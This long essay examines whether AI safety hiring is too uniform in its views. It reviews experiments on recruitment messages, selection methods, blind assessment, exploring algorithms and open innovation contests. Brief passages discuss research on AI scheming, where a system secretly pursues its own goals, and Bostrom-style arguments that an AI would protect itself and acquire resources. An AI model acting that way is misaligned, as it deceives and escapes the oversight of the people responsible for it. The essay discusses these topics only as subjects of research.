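Outsiders who do get hired can bring ideas with them. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) examines the hiring of 5,032 faculty at all 205 American computer science departments that grant PhDs. For five popular research topics, it finds that new faculty helped spread ideas between departments. It also simulates the spread of ideas with epidemic models, and finds that an idea from a less prestigious department has to be better to spread as far as one from a prestigious department.

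If AI safety works the same way, an organisation that recruits mostly from the same few fellowships will keep getting the same ideas. A good method from an unfamiliar university may have trouble getting noticed unless someone from there gets a job in the field.

### Arguments that AI safety is too uniform

Critics within AI safety have also worried about correlated mistakes. One argued that established researchers often don't think newcomers are worth talking to until they have absorbed *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky's essays. This spares the researchers from repeatedly explaining why people can't simply unplug a dangerous AI. But most newcomers then start with the same view of the problem, and if part of it is wrong, few people are well placed to notice.

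The critic's example was a confusion Ben Garfinkel had found in some of the field's classic arguments. These arguments didn't properly distinguish a sudden jump to human-level AI from a sudden jump from human level to superintelligence, so they made a catastrophic jump seem more likely than it was.

One researcher, who had begun working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, disagreed that the field was so uniform. This researcher had a background in numerical algorithms, and had known about MIRI and disliked its approach. They thought many of the classic arguments needed only small repairs. Their judgment is better evidence for the arguments than another endorsement from someone who learned about AI safety from the same books. But they had started talking to others in the field almost immediately, so their view wasn't fully independent.

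In *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer made a broader argument about effective altruism, the movement that supplied many of AI safety's early recruits. Cremer accepted that working with people who agree with you is efficient, but argued that a movement trying to do the most good will inevitably make mistakes, because nobody is sure what the most good is, and needs people who will notice them. Members are less likely to notice mistakes if they share the same blind spots and defer to the same admired leaders. Cremer also observed that being "value-aligned" seemed to involve accepting the movement's methods and priorities as well as its values. Cremer explained well how a group could fail to correct itself, but didn't establish how often effective altruists have failed to do so.

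*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts around the 1970s to teach apes human language. Some of the ape researchers were too quick to see human abilities in their animals, and relied on striking anecdotes without a clear theory of what would count as language. The paper argues that research on scheming has similar weaknesses.

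Summerfield and colleagues linked this partly to the make-up of the field. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they write that most papers reporting such behaviour come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that already expected very powerful AI soon. People who are worried about AI may read too much into an ambiguous result. Summerfield and colleagues wanted stronger evidence because they took the danger seriously. Better experiments would help no matter who ran them, but a sceptical colleague has more reason to ask for a missing control group.

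Bias can also favor optimism about AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Researchers with opposite biases can correct each other's mistakes, but only if they read each other's work.

According to Transformer, some academics who study language processing are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability often ignore academic conferences and reinvent existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing at such conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

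### Arguments for shared premises

Researchers in mature sciences take many things for granted. Biologists don't debate Lamarck's theory before each experiment, and an AI safety team that constantly debated whether AI could be dangerous would get little else done. Speed matters more if time is short. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Under that pressure, a quick conversation with someone who shares your assumptions may be more useful than a thorough review by a stranger.

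The field also had little choice about its early recruits. Krueger says that until quite recently, most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Few people would work on the problem unless writers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had convinced them, so a less uniform field would probably have been much smaller. This defence is weaker for recruitment today. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, so employers can choose from a wider range of people.

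Some disagreement is error. Researchers who keep testing a bad method have less time for a good one, and in medicine this may harm patients. An outsider's estimate is also less useful if it's inaccurate. If the outsider's errors are independent of the field's but have ten times the variance, the estimate adds only a tenth as much information as an independent estimate as accurate as the field's, and giving it too much weight could make the field's conclusions less accurate.

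Companies can also exploit a field's tolerance for disagreement. The tobacco industry paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. AI companies could fund researchers who sincerely believe that the dangers are small. Close ties among researchers may help a field resist this influence. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model in which some participants only want to win others over to their view, and well-connected groups do better than sparse ones.

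Mission alignment may also protect the field's purpose. Most of the money in AI goes to people who make systems more capable or more profitable, and a safety team that didn't care about catastrophe could easily drift toward that work. According to Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their researchers could publish once they began to commercialise their products, and one former OpenAI employee said the review process influenced which projects people took on. Employees who care about safety for its own sake have a reason to resist such pressure. Fast growth makes mission alignment more important. If 30% of an organisation's staff are new each year and everyone is equally likely to leave, only 17% of the staff after five years will have been there at the start.

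This is a good reason to hire people who share the organisation's aims, but a much weaker reason to hire people who share its beliefs. A hospital wants all its doctors to care whether patients recover, but if it hired only doctors who tended to make the same diagnosis, a second opinion would be of little use.

Aims and beliefs are related, but a person can care deeply about preventing catastrophe and still think that misuse is a greater danger than misalignment, or that human-level AI is decades away. Asking applicants to rank the risks, as MATS did, mainly tests their beliefs. To learn about their aims, an employer could ask what they would do if their project turned out to be publishable but useless for safety.

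Shared beliefs do less harm among six engineers working on one project than among the people who choose projects for the whole field. If the engineers are wrong about the main danger, another team can prove it. But if the main funders and the people who select fellows make the same mistake, researchers with a better idea may never get the money or time to test it, and the field could keep rejecting the idea for lack of evidence.

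## Recruitment designs that change who applies

An organisation that wants researchers with different views first has to get them to apply. Economists have tested several ways of changing who applies for jobs, training programmes and university places, and some small changes had large effects. But the experiments took place outside AI safety and mostly measured applicants' skill, commitment, sex or ethnicity, so they give only indirect evidence on whether the same methods would attract people with different threat models.

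### Careers or service

In 2010 Zambia's government created a civil-service job, community health assistant, to provide care to households in remote areas. Charities and religious groups had usually provided this care, often through volunteers. Officials hoped the prospect of a career would attract skilled people, but worried it would also attract people who cared less about their neighbours.

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested this by randomly assigning 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters. One stressed serving the community, while the other stressed career prospects and listed jobs the post could lead to, such as nurse or clinical officer. Both posters listed the same required qualifications. The government received 2,457 applications, and 1,585 eligible applicants came to an interview.

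The career poster didn't attract more people than the community poster, but those it attracted had higher exam scores, averaging 24.8 compared with 23.3, and had passed more science subjects. They scored slightly lower on a measure of commitment to the community, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Local panels then chose mainly from the most capable applicants, who were about equally committed whichever poster they had seen. All the recruits trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied. Recruits from the career-poster districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. Few recruits from either group used the job to advance their careers, and by 2019 only five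 of the 307 who started work had applied for higher professional training.

The researchers argue that able people have better alternatives, so they take a modest public job only if they care about it. In a simplified version of their model, people apply if the job's material benefits plus their commitment (from 0 to 10) exceed their ability, which determines what they could earn elsewhere. If the benefits are worth 5, someone with an ability of 14 applies only if their commitment is above 9. Raising the benefits to 8 lowers that threshold to 6, so the new applicants at that level of ability are less committed. But the job now also attracts people with an ability of 17 whose commitment is above 9. The best applicants are therefore three points more able than before and just as committed. Raising the benefits would reduce commitment among hires if the employer picked applicants at random,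 but not if it picked the most able.

AI safety organisations that worry about attracting careerists have less reason to worry about strong machine-learning engineers, who can usually earn more by making AI systems more capable. An engineer who applies for a safety job anyway probably cares about safety. The argument is weaker for historians and philosophers, because the skills that would make them useful to AI safety may not earn them much elsewhere. A well-paid safety job could attract very able historians who don't care about the problem.

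### Messages about diversity

*Increasing Workplace Diversity* (Flory, Leibbrandt and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with an American financial company that was recruiting first- and second-year students to a professional development programme. Students who followed a link in the company's e-mail saw one of seven messages, chosen at random, at the top of an otherwise identical web page. Four messages described how much the company valued diversity among its employees. Two encouraged students from many fields, including some not usually associated with finance, and one was neutral. The table combines the messages of each kind.

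| Message | Black and Hispanic students who showed interest | Black and Hispanic students who applied | Other students who showed interest | Other students who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 17% | 30% | 22% |
| The company values diversity | 48% | 38% | 33% | 24% |
| Many fields of study are welcome | 25% | 20% | 38% | 28% |

The diversity messages more than doubled the application rate among Black and Hispanic students and didn't discourage anyone else from applying. The quality of applicants doesn't seem to have fallen. The selection committee didn't know which message each applicant had seen, and it chose 12% of the Black and Hispanic students who had seen a diversity message, compared with 4% of those who had seen the neutral one.

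These percentages come from very few people. Only 166 of the 1,121 students were Black or Hispanic, so about 24 of them would have seen the neutral message, and 17% of 24 is four people. The effects on interest and applications are larger than chance would easily produce, but the simple comparison of selection rates is not statistically significant. The messages had no clear effect on women, who already made up almost half of the sample.

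Of these messages, the appeal to many fields of study is closest to what AI safety might try. In the experiment, it was meant to narrow the gap between ethnic groups, but it had no clear effect on that gap. Flory and colleagues' main results don't cover what the applicants studied, so they wouldn't show whether the message attracted many more psychologists.

Standard legal wording about equal opportunity seems to do much less. In *Do equal employment opportunity statements encourage racial minorities?*, Leibbrandt and List (2025) ran an experiment with more than 2,000 job-seekers in ten American cities. Some saw a job advertisement with an equal opportunity statement, and others saw it without one. The statement didn't make people from racial minorities more willing to apply, and in some cities it discouraged them. Leibbrandt and List titled a 2018 version of the study *When Equal Employment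 Opportunity Statements Backfire*, but in the published version they make the more cautious claim that the statements don't help.

The two experiments may have had different results because job-seekers see equal-opportunity statements everywhere and learn nothing from them about a particular employer. Lack of proof is a less likely reason, because Flory and colleagues backed up some of their diversity messages with recruitment figures or a quotation from the chief executive, and these messages worked no better than the unsupported ones.

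### Correcting a stereotype

People may also not apply because they think a job is for somebody else. Del Carpio and Guadalupe (2019), in *More Women in Tech?*, tested this with a non-profit that runs a five-month, women-only course teaching low-income women in Latin America to write software. In Lima, where 7% of coders were women, they randomly showed potential applicants either general information about the course or the same information with an added section about technology firms wanting to recruit women, a successful graduate, and a network of women that students could join.

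The added section raised the application rate from 7% to 15%. The average applicant was now weaker on tests of general reasoning and coding, but the best applicants, those the course would admit, were stronger. Evidently, some very able women had not been applying before.

A second experiment, in Mexico City, began with the full message and removed one part at a time. The successful graduate had the largest effect, and the information about women's prospects and the network each had about half as much.

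In the published version of the study, Del Carpio and Guadalupe (2022) stress that a larger but weaker pool costs more to screen. Suppose a new advertisement raises the number of applicants from 70 to 150, and the number of suitable ones from 20 to 30. An organisation that tests everyone finds ten more suitable people. But if it has time to test only 70 applicants, chosen at random, it will find 14 suitable people on average, six fewer than before. AI safety employers who already receive hundreds of applications for a post could easily end up finding fewer suitable people too, so they should improve their screening before they advertise more widely.

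Of these studies, the Lima experiment also comes closest to providing evidence about worldviews. Women who applied after seeing the added section had, on average, more traditional views of women's roles and associated technology more strongly with men than women who applied without seeing it. The section seems to have attracted women whose beliefs had kept them from applying, so it changed the mix of beliefs among applicants as well as their number.

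Something similar could happen in AI safety. A lawyer may assume that the field is only for programmers who expect a catastrophe within five years. An advertisement describing the work of a lawyer who thinks human-level AI is decades away would correct both assumptions, and might attract others who held them. The advertisement would have to be accurate, because an organisation that rejected everyone with long timelines would be wasting these applicants' time.

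### Concrete offers

Information alone often has little effect. In 2013, Hoxby and Turner reported that packets of information costing about $6 per student led more able students from poor families to apply to and enrol in selective American colleges. But the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, later tried a similar approach with about 785,000 students. Gurantz and colleagues (2021), in *A National-Level Informational Experiment to Promote Enrollment in Selective Colleges*, found that it made almost no difference to where students enrolled.

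The University of Michigan made a firmer offer in a trial known as HAIL, after the scholarship. *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers used state records to find able, low-income pupils and randomly divided their schools into groups. Pupils at one group of schools received a personal letter promising four years of free tuition if the university admitted them.

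Of the pupils who received the promise, 68% applied to the university and 27% enrolled, compared with 26% and 12% of the others. Pupils still had to win admission in the usual way. Most of those admitted would have qualified for about as much aid without the promise, but they would have learned this only after applying.

AI safety newcomers face similar uncertainty when they spend months preparing for jobs they may not get. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research in 2022 with a personal grant, before founding Apollo Research. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he recalls worrying about money and a stable career, and says that after the grant "there was no excuse anymore". The grant also showed that someone thought the work was worth betting on.

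A fellowship could make an offer like Michigan's to people outside the field. For example, it could write to 300 economists who study how institutions fail and promise each of them a paid three-month place if they pass a work test. This needn't cost much more than an ordinary fellowship, since the stipends would be the same.

Who gets invited depends on where organisers find names. Michigan's researchers found pupils in state records, so a pupil didn't need to know anyone at the university. Personal outreach in AI safety has often started from people the organisers already knew. Aric Floyd, who had acted in film and television, told Asya Bergal that direct invitations from well-connected members of the community were a major influence. Floyd, who now presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, brought an unusual skill into the field but already knew the leaders of Stanford's effective altruism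 group. Organisers could reach people without such contacts by taking names from faculty directories, professional bodies or the programmes of other fields' conferences.

### Programmes inside organisations

Flory and colleagues report that nearly all of the 500 largest American companies have a permanent programme to diversify their workforce. Such programmes have had modest results overall. In American companies with at least 100 employees, the share of managers who were Black men rose only from 3% in 1985 to 3.3% in 2014.

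*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 private workplaces, using three decades of federal employment records and a survey of when each workplace introduced each programme. The largest increases in the numbers of women and Black people in management came after employers made somebody responsible for results, by setting up a committee, appointing staff or adopting a plan with goals. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Training and appraisals meant to reduce managers' bias had the least effect, although they worked better where somebody was responsible for results.

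Employers chose these programmes themselves, so those that appointed staff may have been more determined to change. The finding still makes sense, because someone who has to explain the figures every year has a reason to find out what is going wrong, while a manager can sit through a training session and go on hiring in the same way.

Most AI safety organisations are too small to appoint someone to monitor who applies and who drops out, so fellowships and funders are better placed to do it. One person at a large fellowship could track which disciplines, countries and threat models are represented among its applicants, at which stage each group drops out, and whether the reasons are sound. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so money shouldn't be the obstacle.

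### Testing for worldviews

Applicants who vary more by sex or ethnicity won't necessarily vary more in opinion, especially if the organisation screens for particular views of the risks. AI safety programmes could test directly whether advertising changes the worldviews found among their applicants. A fellowship could randomly show each visitor one of two versions of its application page. One would describe the standard account of misaligned AI taking control. The other would explain that the field disagrees about the main danger, and would describe researchers who work on misuse, human takeover or failures of institutions. The fellowship would ask applicants to rank the risks but wouldn't use their answers to select them.

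If each version of the page drew 3,000 applications, half as many as SPAR's latest round, and 10% of applicants had an unusual ranking for one version and 12.5% for the other, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The fellowship should also compare the *number* of unusual applicants, since a page could raise their share just by discouraging other people from applying. It should also check how many unusual applicants reach the final stages of selection.

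### Fellowships for other disciplines and regions

Some AI safety programmes recruit outsiders by discipline. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a summer fellowship for researchers in fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience and the social sciences, and pairs each fellow with a mentor who works on AI safety. An ecologist, for example, might use knowledge of competition between species to study what happens when many AI systems compete.

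Mentored fellowships give newcomers someone who can later vouch for them, but may also limit how much they change the field. If the mentor chooses the problem and the fellow supplies a new method, the field's methods become more varied while its threat models stay the same. A fellow who thinks the mentor is worried about the wrong danger would need enough freedom to work on a different one.

The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship gave its members more room to question the field's basic arguments. In 2023 it paid a group of academic philosophers to spend several months in San Francisco working on AI safety. One of them, Dmitri Gallow, examined Bostrom's classic argument that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Gallow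 found that the agent was biased toward keeping its desires and toward choices that left it more options later, but had no general bias toward most of the other behaviours Bostrom listed. Gallow concluded that the result supported Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

Two other fellows, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argued in a 2023 paper that agents built on language models make an existential catastrophe less likely, partly because people can give them goals in ordinary language and read their plans. Both arguments may be wrong, and philosophers are trained to criticize arguments whoever pays them. But researchers who had learned the classic arguments as beginners had less reason to start by questioning them. Members of a cohort from one discipline may also find it easier to keep their own standards than a lone philosopher in a team of engineers, because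 they can check their doubts with each other.

Neither programme chose its fellows at random or followed a comparison group, so we can't tell how many fellows would have worked on AI safety without the programmes. A better test would follow unsuccessful finalists as well as fellows, and record who stays in the field, who cites their work and whether established researchers change their plans because of it.

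Other programmes recruit by region. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers to work on AI safety and governance, and Condor Camp has introduced Brazilian students to the field. These programmes can reach people with no campus group nearby. They may add little intellectual variety if they teach the same reading list, although someone from a country that imports all its AI systems may notice different dangers than someone who lives near the companies that build them.

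A local training programme also can't remove obstacles that come later. Some employers ask finalists to come in person for a work test of several days. Finalists may need a visa, money for travel and permission to take a week off work before they have a job offer. A remote test would let more of them take part.

### Events for opposing camps

The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, invites people who disagree about AI, including safety researchers, sceptics and people who want faster progress. It could create some of the weak ties through which people later hear of jobs and ideas, although it isn't a recruitment programme.

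Rachel Weinberg, who founded The Curve, got into effective altruism through friends at school and started a group at university. She told Bergal that an earlier conference, Future Forum, had inspired The Curve, and that living in the Bay Area had helped make it possible. She had met one of Future Forum's organisers at the same small workshop series that launched Max Nadeau's career. Coefficient Giving has also funded The Curve. So a close-knit network produced and paid for an event meant to reach people outside it. This is unsurprising, since organisers need contacts and money, but insiders will also tend to decide which opponents are worth inviting.

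Nobody seems to have published evidence of what such events achieve. A weekend of friendly conversations may not change anyone's views or contacts. The organisers could ask attendees a year later whether they had since worked with, hired or funded anyone from another camp, and whether a conversation at the event had changed their plans. They could also learn from people who declined to come, who are probably the hardest to reach.

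### Experienced people trying to enter

The experiments on advertising mostly follow people only until they apply or are selected. Experienced professionals who try to move into AI safety report most of their trouble after that point. The 18 job-seekers in the 2026 interviews about generalist roles averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government, healthcare and technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences.

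One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totaling eight hours and then a work trial. Another completed weeks of tests, then learned that the final interviewer hadn't seen the results. Some application forms that were supposed to take half an hour contained several essay questions.

Long application processes take far more of the applicants' time than the employer's. If 670 people each spend four hours applying for one post, they spend 2,680 hours in total, 48 times as long as a recruiter who spends five minutes on each application. Some applicants now use AI to write their applications in minutes, so the total could be much lower, but most of the burden then falls on people who still write their own. Asking for a short first application, and for essays only from people with a real chance, would reduce that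 burden.

Some entrants couldn't work out what employers wanted. One, with about 15 years' experience in digital products, found organisations that couldn't think of a use for those skills. Another heard that the way to stand out was to build something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, heard from several people in AI safety that former officials are too rigid and rule-bound. The worker replied that public health often means tackling new problems with too little information and money, which sounds similar to AI safety.

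These misunderstandings could narrow the field's range of views as well as skills. An employer who can't tell what a regulator's experience is worth will also have trouble judging the regulator's view that a popular safety proposal would fail in practice. An assessor from the candidate's profession, borrowed from another organisation for a day if necessary, could help the employer judge both.

Rejected applicants often get no useful feedback, so they can't tell whether they lack a skill, described it badly or were unlucky. Employers also hear little criticism of their hiring. One applicant kept quiet about a hiring process because the organisation was also a reference and its staff were in close contact with other possible employers. In a small field, people who have gone through hiring as outsiders may be the least free to describe it. An intermediary could collect their comments and pass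 them on without names.

Money also limits who can keep trying. Three of the 18 obtained a grant or a paid fellowship, and three said they could afford the move but knew others who couldn't. Seven eventually felt unable to go on. One described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Five turned to their own projects, some of which became companies or other organisations. These new organisations may try ideas that no established group would have hired anyone to pursue, though their founders will still need funders to take them seriously.

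The interviews don't show how often good applicants fail. The interviewers didn't separate people who had already got in from those still trying, and some of the 18 may not have been the best candidates for the jobs they wanted. Employers also have reason to be cautious, because a bad hire can do real damage in a small team. But some would rather leave a post empty for months than risk a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that there is very little time.

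Organisations such as Successif advise mid-career professionals who want to work on AI risk, but advice can't make employers recognise unfamiliar experience. One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. It gave graduates of any discipline the same national assessment, which tested whether they could write, analyse a problem and recommend what to do. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency for two years of paid work, during which the fellow and the agency found out whether they suited each other.

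The federal government could do this because it was a single employer. In AI safety, dozens of small organisations would have to agree on a test and trust its results. They could start with generalist jobs, where several employers want similar skills and each now tests hundreds of applicants separately. A shared test would also spare an applicant, such as a hospital administrator, from proving the same abilities to each employer.

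## Selection methods and open calls that let outsiders succeed

Advertising a fellowship can attract many new applicants, but the assessors may still choose only people they already know. Outsiders have a better chance when assessors judge everyone on something outsiders can also provide, such as a work sample. An employer can also hide applicants' names, or deliberately interview kinds of applicants it knows little about. A funder can go further and publish a problem for anyone to solve.

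### How well selection methods predict performance

Psychologists measure a selection method's *validity* as the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. For years, the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why many of those figures were too high.

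The people an employer hires usually have a narrower range of test scores than the people who applied, which makes the test look less useful than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers hadn't chosen using the test, so the range of their scores was hardly narrowed and the correlation needed little adjustment.

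The table's last column shows what the revised figures mean for an employer that picks the top scorer of 20 candidates, assuming scores and performance are normally distributed.

| Method | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Revised validity where the method works poorly (10th percentile) | Expected performance of the top scorer of 20, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
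| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.35 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.13 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions about the job, and interviewers score the answers against a fixed standard. An unstructured interview is more like a conversation, which leaves more room for the interviewer to warm to someone with the same hobbies. Structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones in both the older figures and the revised ones from Sackett and colleagues, though some psychologists think the revision removed too much of the old statistical adjustment.

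A work sample is a piece of the job, such as finding the mistake in an experiment. Work samples predict performance less well than structured interviews on average, but their validity varies less across settings.

None of these methods is automatically fair to outsiders. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit jobs in which people learn the skills after they start. A historian who could have learned to train a language model in three months would fail a test that requires candidates to do it. Interviewers can also ask everyone the wrong question in a structured interview, such as which AI safety events they have attended.

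Most of the studies behind these figures also measured performance by supervisors' ratings. If supervisors rate people more highly for agreeing with them, a method that selects for agreement will look valid.

The revised list doesn't include references. The 1998 review put them at 0.26 and trial periods at 0.44, but those figures may need revising too. A private opinion from a researcher whose standards the employer knows is probably more informative than an ordinary reference, but 0.26 is still modest for a method that AI safety managers trust more than interviews.

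AI safety organisations use work tests heavily, and at least one has seen a candidate with an unremarkable background outperform people with impressive CVs. But apart from MATS's discouraging results for its coding test, nobody seems to have published figures on how well these tests predict job performance. An organisation that keeps its old test scores could compare them with how well its staff later performed, though it would need to pool results with other organisations to get a large enough sample.

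### Blind assessment

Starting in the 1970s, many American orchestras put a screen between the jury and the musician at auditions. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse used audition records to study the effect on women in *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000). In the raw figures, women did worse behind a screen. Goldin and Rouse thought this might be because screens had encouraged weaker female players to audition, so they compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen. In that comparison, a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from some preliminary rounds by about half and her chance of winning the final severalfold, but it lowered her chance of advancing from the semi-finals.

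In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that this evidence is weak. The comparison depends on musicians who auditioned under both systems, and too few of them were in the later rounds to give precise results. Gelman could not find good statistical support for the two famous figures. Goldin and Rouse had acknowledged that some estimates were very uncertain, but people who cite the study often omit this warning. Screens may well have helped women, but the study doesn't establish by how much, or rule out that they made little difference.

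Research is also harder to judge blind than music. Judges can hear a violinist's whole performance from behind a screen, but a research proposal partly describes work that hasn't been done yet, so assessors want to know whether the applicant can do it. In a small field, they may also guess who wrote the proposal.

More importantly for intellectual diversity, reviewers can still see an applicant's views when the name is hidden. For example, they can tell when an anonymous proposal treats misaligned AI as a minor danger. Blind assessment should therefore help an unknown person with a familiar idea more than it helps anyone with an unfamiliar one.

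An organisation could get some of the benefit by scoring anonymous work first and looking at names and references only when choosing among the people who pass.

### Hiring as exploration

An employer that has rarely interviewed philosophers has little idea how well they would do, and it will never find out if it interviews only the kinds of people who have succeeded before. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) designed a CV-screening algorithm to avoid this problem by giving extra weight to the kinds of candidates it had little data on.

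They used records of 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the basis of the application alone. Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then had each choose among the applicants from 2018 and early 2019. The first algorithm ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The second added a bonus to that estimate:

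1.96 × √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here, x lists the candidate's recorded characteristics, such as degrees and work history, and x̄ is the average among past interviewees. V measures how much information past interviewees provide about each characteristic. The bonus is largest for candidates who differ from the average in ways that few past interviewees did.

With a single yes-or-no characteristic, the bonus formula reduces to 1.96 × √[(1 − p)/k], where k is the number of past interviewees with the characteristic and p is their share of the total. Suppose that 25 of 2,500 past interviewees were philosophers, and that the algorithm estimates a new philosopher's chance of being hired at 10% and a computer scientist's at 30%. The philosopher's bonus is 0.39, so their total score is 0.49. The computer scientist gets almost no bonus and scores about 0.30, so the philosopher gets the interview.

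If the company interviews 75 more philosophers and the estimate stays at 10%, the bonus falls to 0.19 and the computer scientist moves ahead. If the philosophers do well, the estimate rises and they keep getting interviews on merit. The algorithm therefore favours unfamiliar groups only until it has enough data on them.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
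|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary algorithm's, but it chose almost six times as many Black and Hispanic candidates. It did better than the recruiters on both measures. Even when the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, it chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

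The recruiters were poor judges of applicants. Among people who got an interview, the ones recruiters would most likely have chosen were no more likely to be hired than the others. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters chose did no better than those chosen by lenient ones.

These results come from old records. The company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have done by looking at similar people it did interview. They checked these estimates in several ways, but a live trial would be more convincing.

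A bigger problem for AI safety is the measure of success, under which a candidate counted as good if the company made an offer and the candidate accepted it. If an AI safety organisation's final interviewers reject everyone who expects human-level AI to take decades, the same algorithm would select a few such people for interviews, then stop selecting them once they were rejected, without testing whether the interviewers were right. To avoid this, the organisation could train the algorithm on a different result, such as independent judges' ratings of people's work two years later. That would require first hiring some people with this view.

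A team of nine is too small to train an algorithm, but it could apply the same idea by reserving two of every 20 interviews for promising people from backgrounds it has rarely considered, and recording the results. Large fellowships could learn much faster, because they choose more than a hundred people from thousands each year.

### Opening the problem as well as the job

A contest lets an organisation use someone's idea without first deciding whether to hire them. InnoCentive, a company founded in 2001, publishes scientific problems that firms can't solve and offers a prize for a solution. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) analysed 166 of these challenges, which involved more than 12,000 scientists. The firms reviewed the solutions without knowing who had sent them.

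Most of the firms had already tried to solve their problems in their own laboratories, some for years. Outsiders solved about three in ten of the problems. In one case, a firm's researchers couldn't explain a toxicology result, and a protein crystallographer solved the problem using methods routine in crystallography.

Jeppesen and Lakhani found that scientists were more likely to win the further a problem was from their field. A plausible reason is that people from a distant field bring methods that nobody close to the problem has tried. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani considered outsiders to the scientific establishment, also did better than men.

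This doesn't mean that a random crystallographer is better at toxicology than a toxicologist. The firms' specialists had already solved the problems that suited their methods, so the contests included only problems they had failed to solve. Entrants also chose which problems to attempt, so a biologist who entered a chemistry contest presumably had some reason to think biology could help.

AI safety has many problems that its specialists have failed to solve, so contests might work well there. But the firms that posted problems on InnoCentive could usually test a solution regardless of who submitted it, for example by checking whether a chemical had the required properties. It's harder to recognise a good plan for keeping a superintelligent AI under control.

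Outsiders can also help choose the questions. In 2010 Harvard Medical School asked anyone, inside or outside the university, what researchers still needed to find out to cure type 1 diabetes. It offered $30,000 in prizes, and entrants didn't have to answer their own question or have the means to study it. *Experiments in Open Innovation at Harvard Medical School* (Guinan, Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) reports that the contest drew 195 entries from 163 people. Twelve entries won, and the winners included an undergraduate and a human-resources professional.

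Harvard then invited its scientists to apply for grants to study the winning topics, and approached researchers who had relevant skills but had never worked on diabetes. Most of the teams that applied were led by people who had done little diabetes research before. The experiment had no comparison group, and a good question doesn't guarantee a useful answer, but the process let people contribute ideas without having the laboratory or reputation to pursue them.

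At fairly low cost, an AI safety funder could ask nurses, auditors and power-station operators which AI failures researchers are neglecting, then pay qualified people to study the best suggestions. This would let practitioners contribute without changing careers.

### Judges and novel ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran the judging at Harvard as an experiment, described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 researchers at the medical school, each of whom scored 15 without knowing who had written them.

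The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in earlier papers. A proposal with three keywords has three pairs, so if two of those pairs were new, its novelty was two-thirds. Judges gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

The second finding seems to contradict Danielle Li's work on the US National Institutes of Health, where reviewers favoured their own areas. Experts may be harsher because they notice more flaws, but more generous when a grant would bring money to their own field. The Harvard judges had less to gain from a generous score.

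The scores can't show whether the judges were wrong to mark novel work down, since many new ideas are bad. But they did so without knowing whose work it was, so removing names won't protect novel work. A funder whose open call attracts unusual proposals may still choose ordinary ones.

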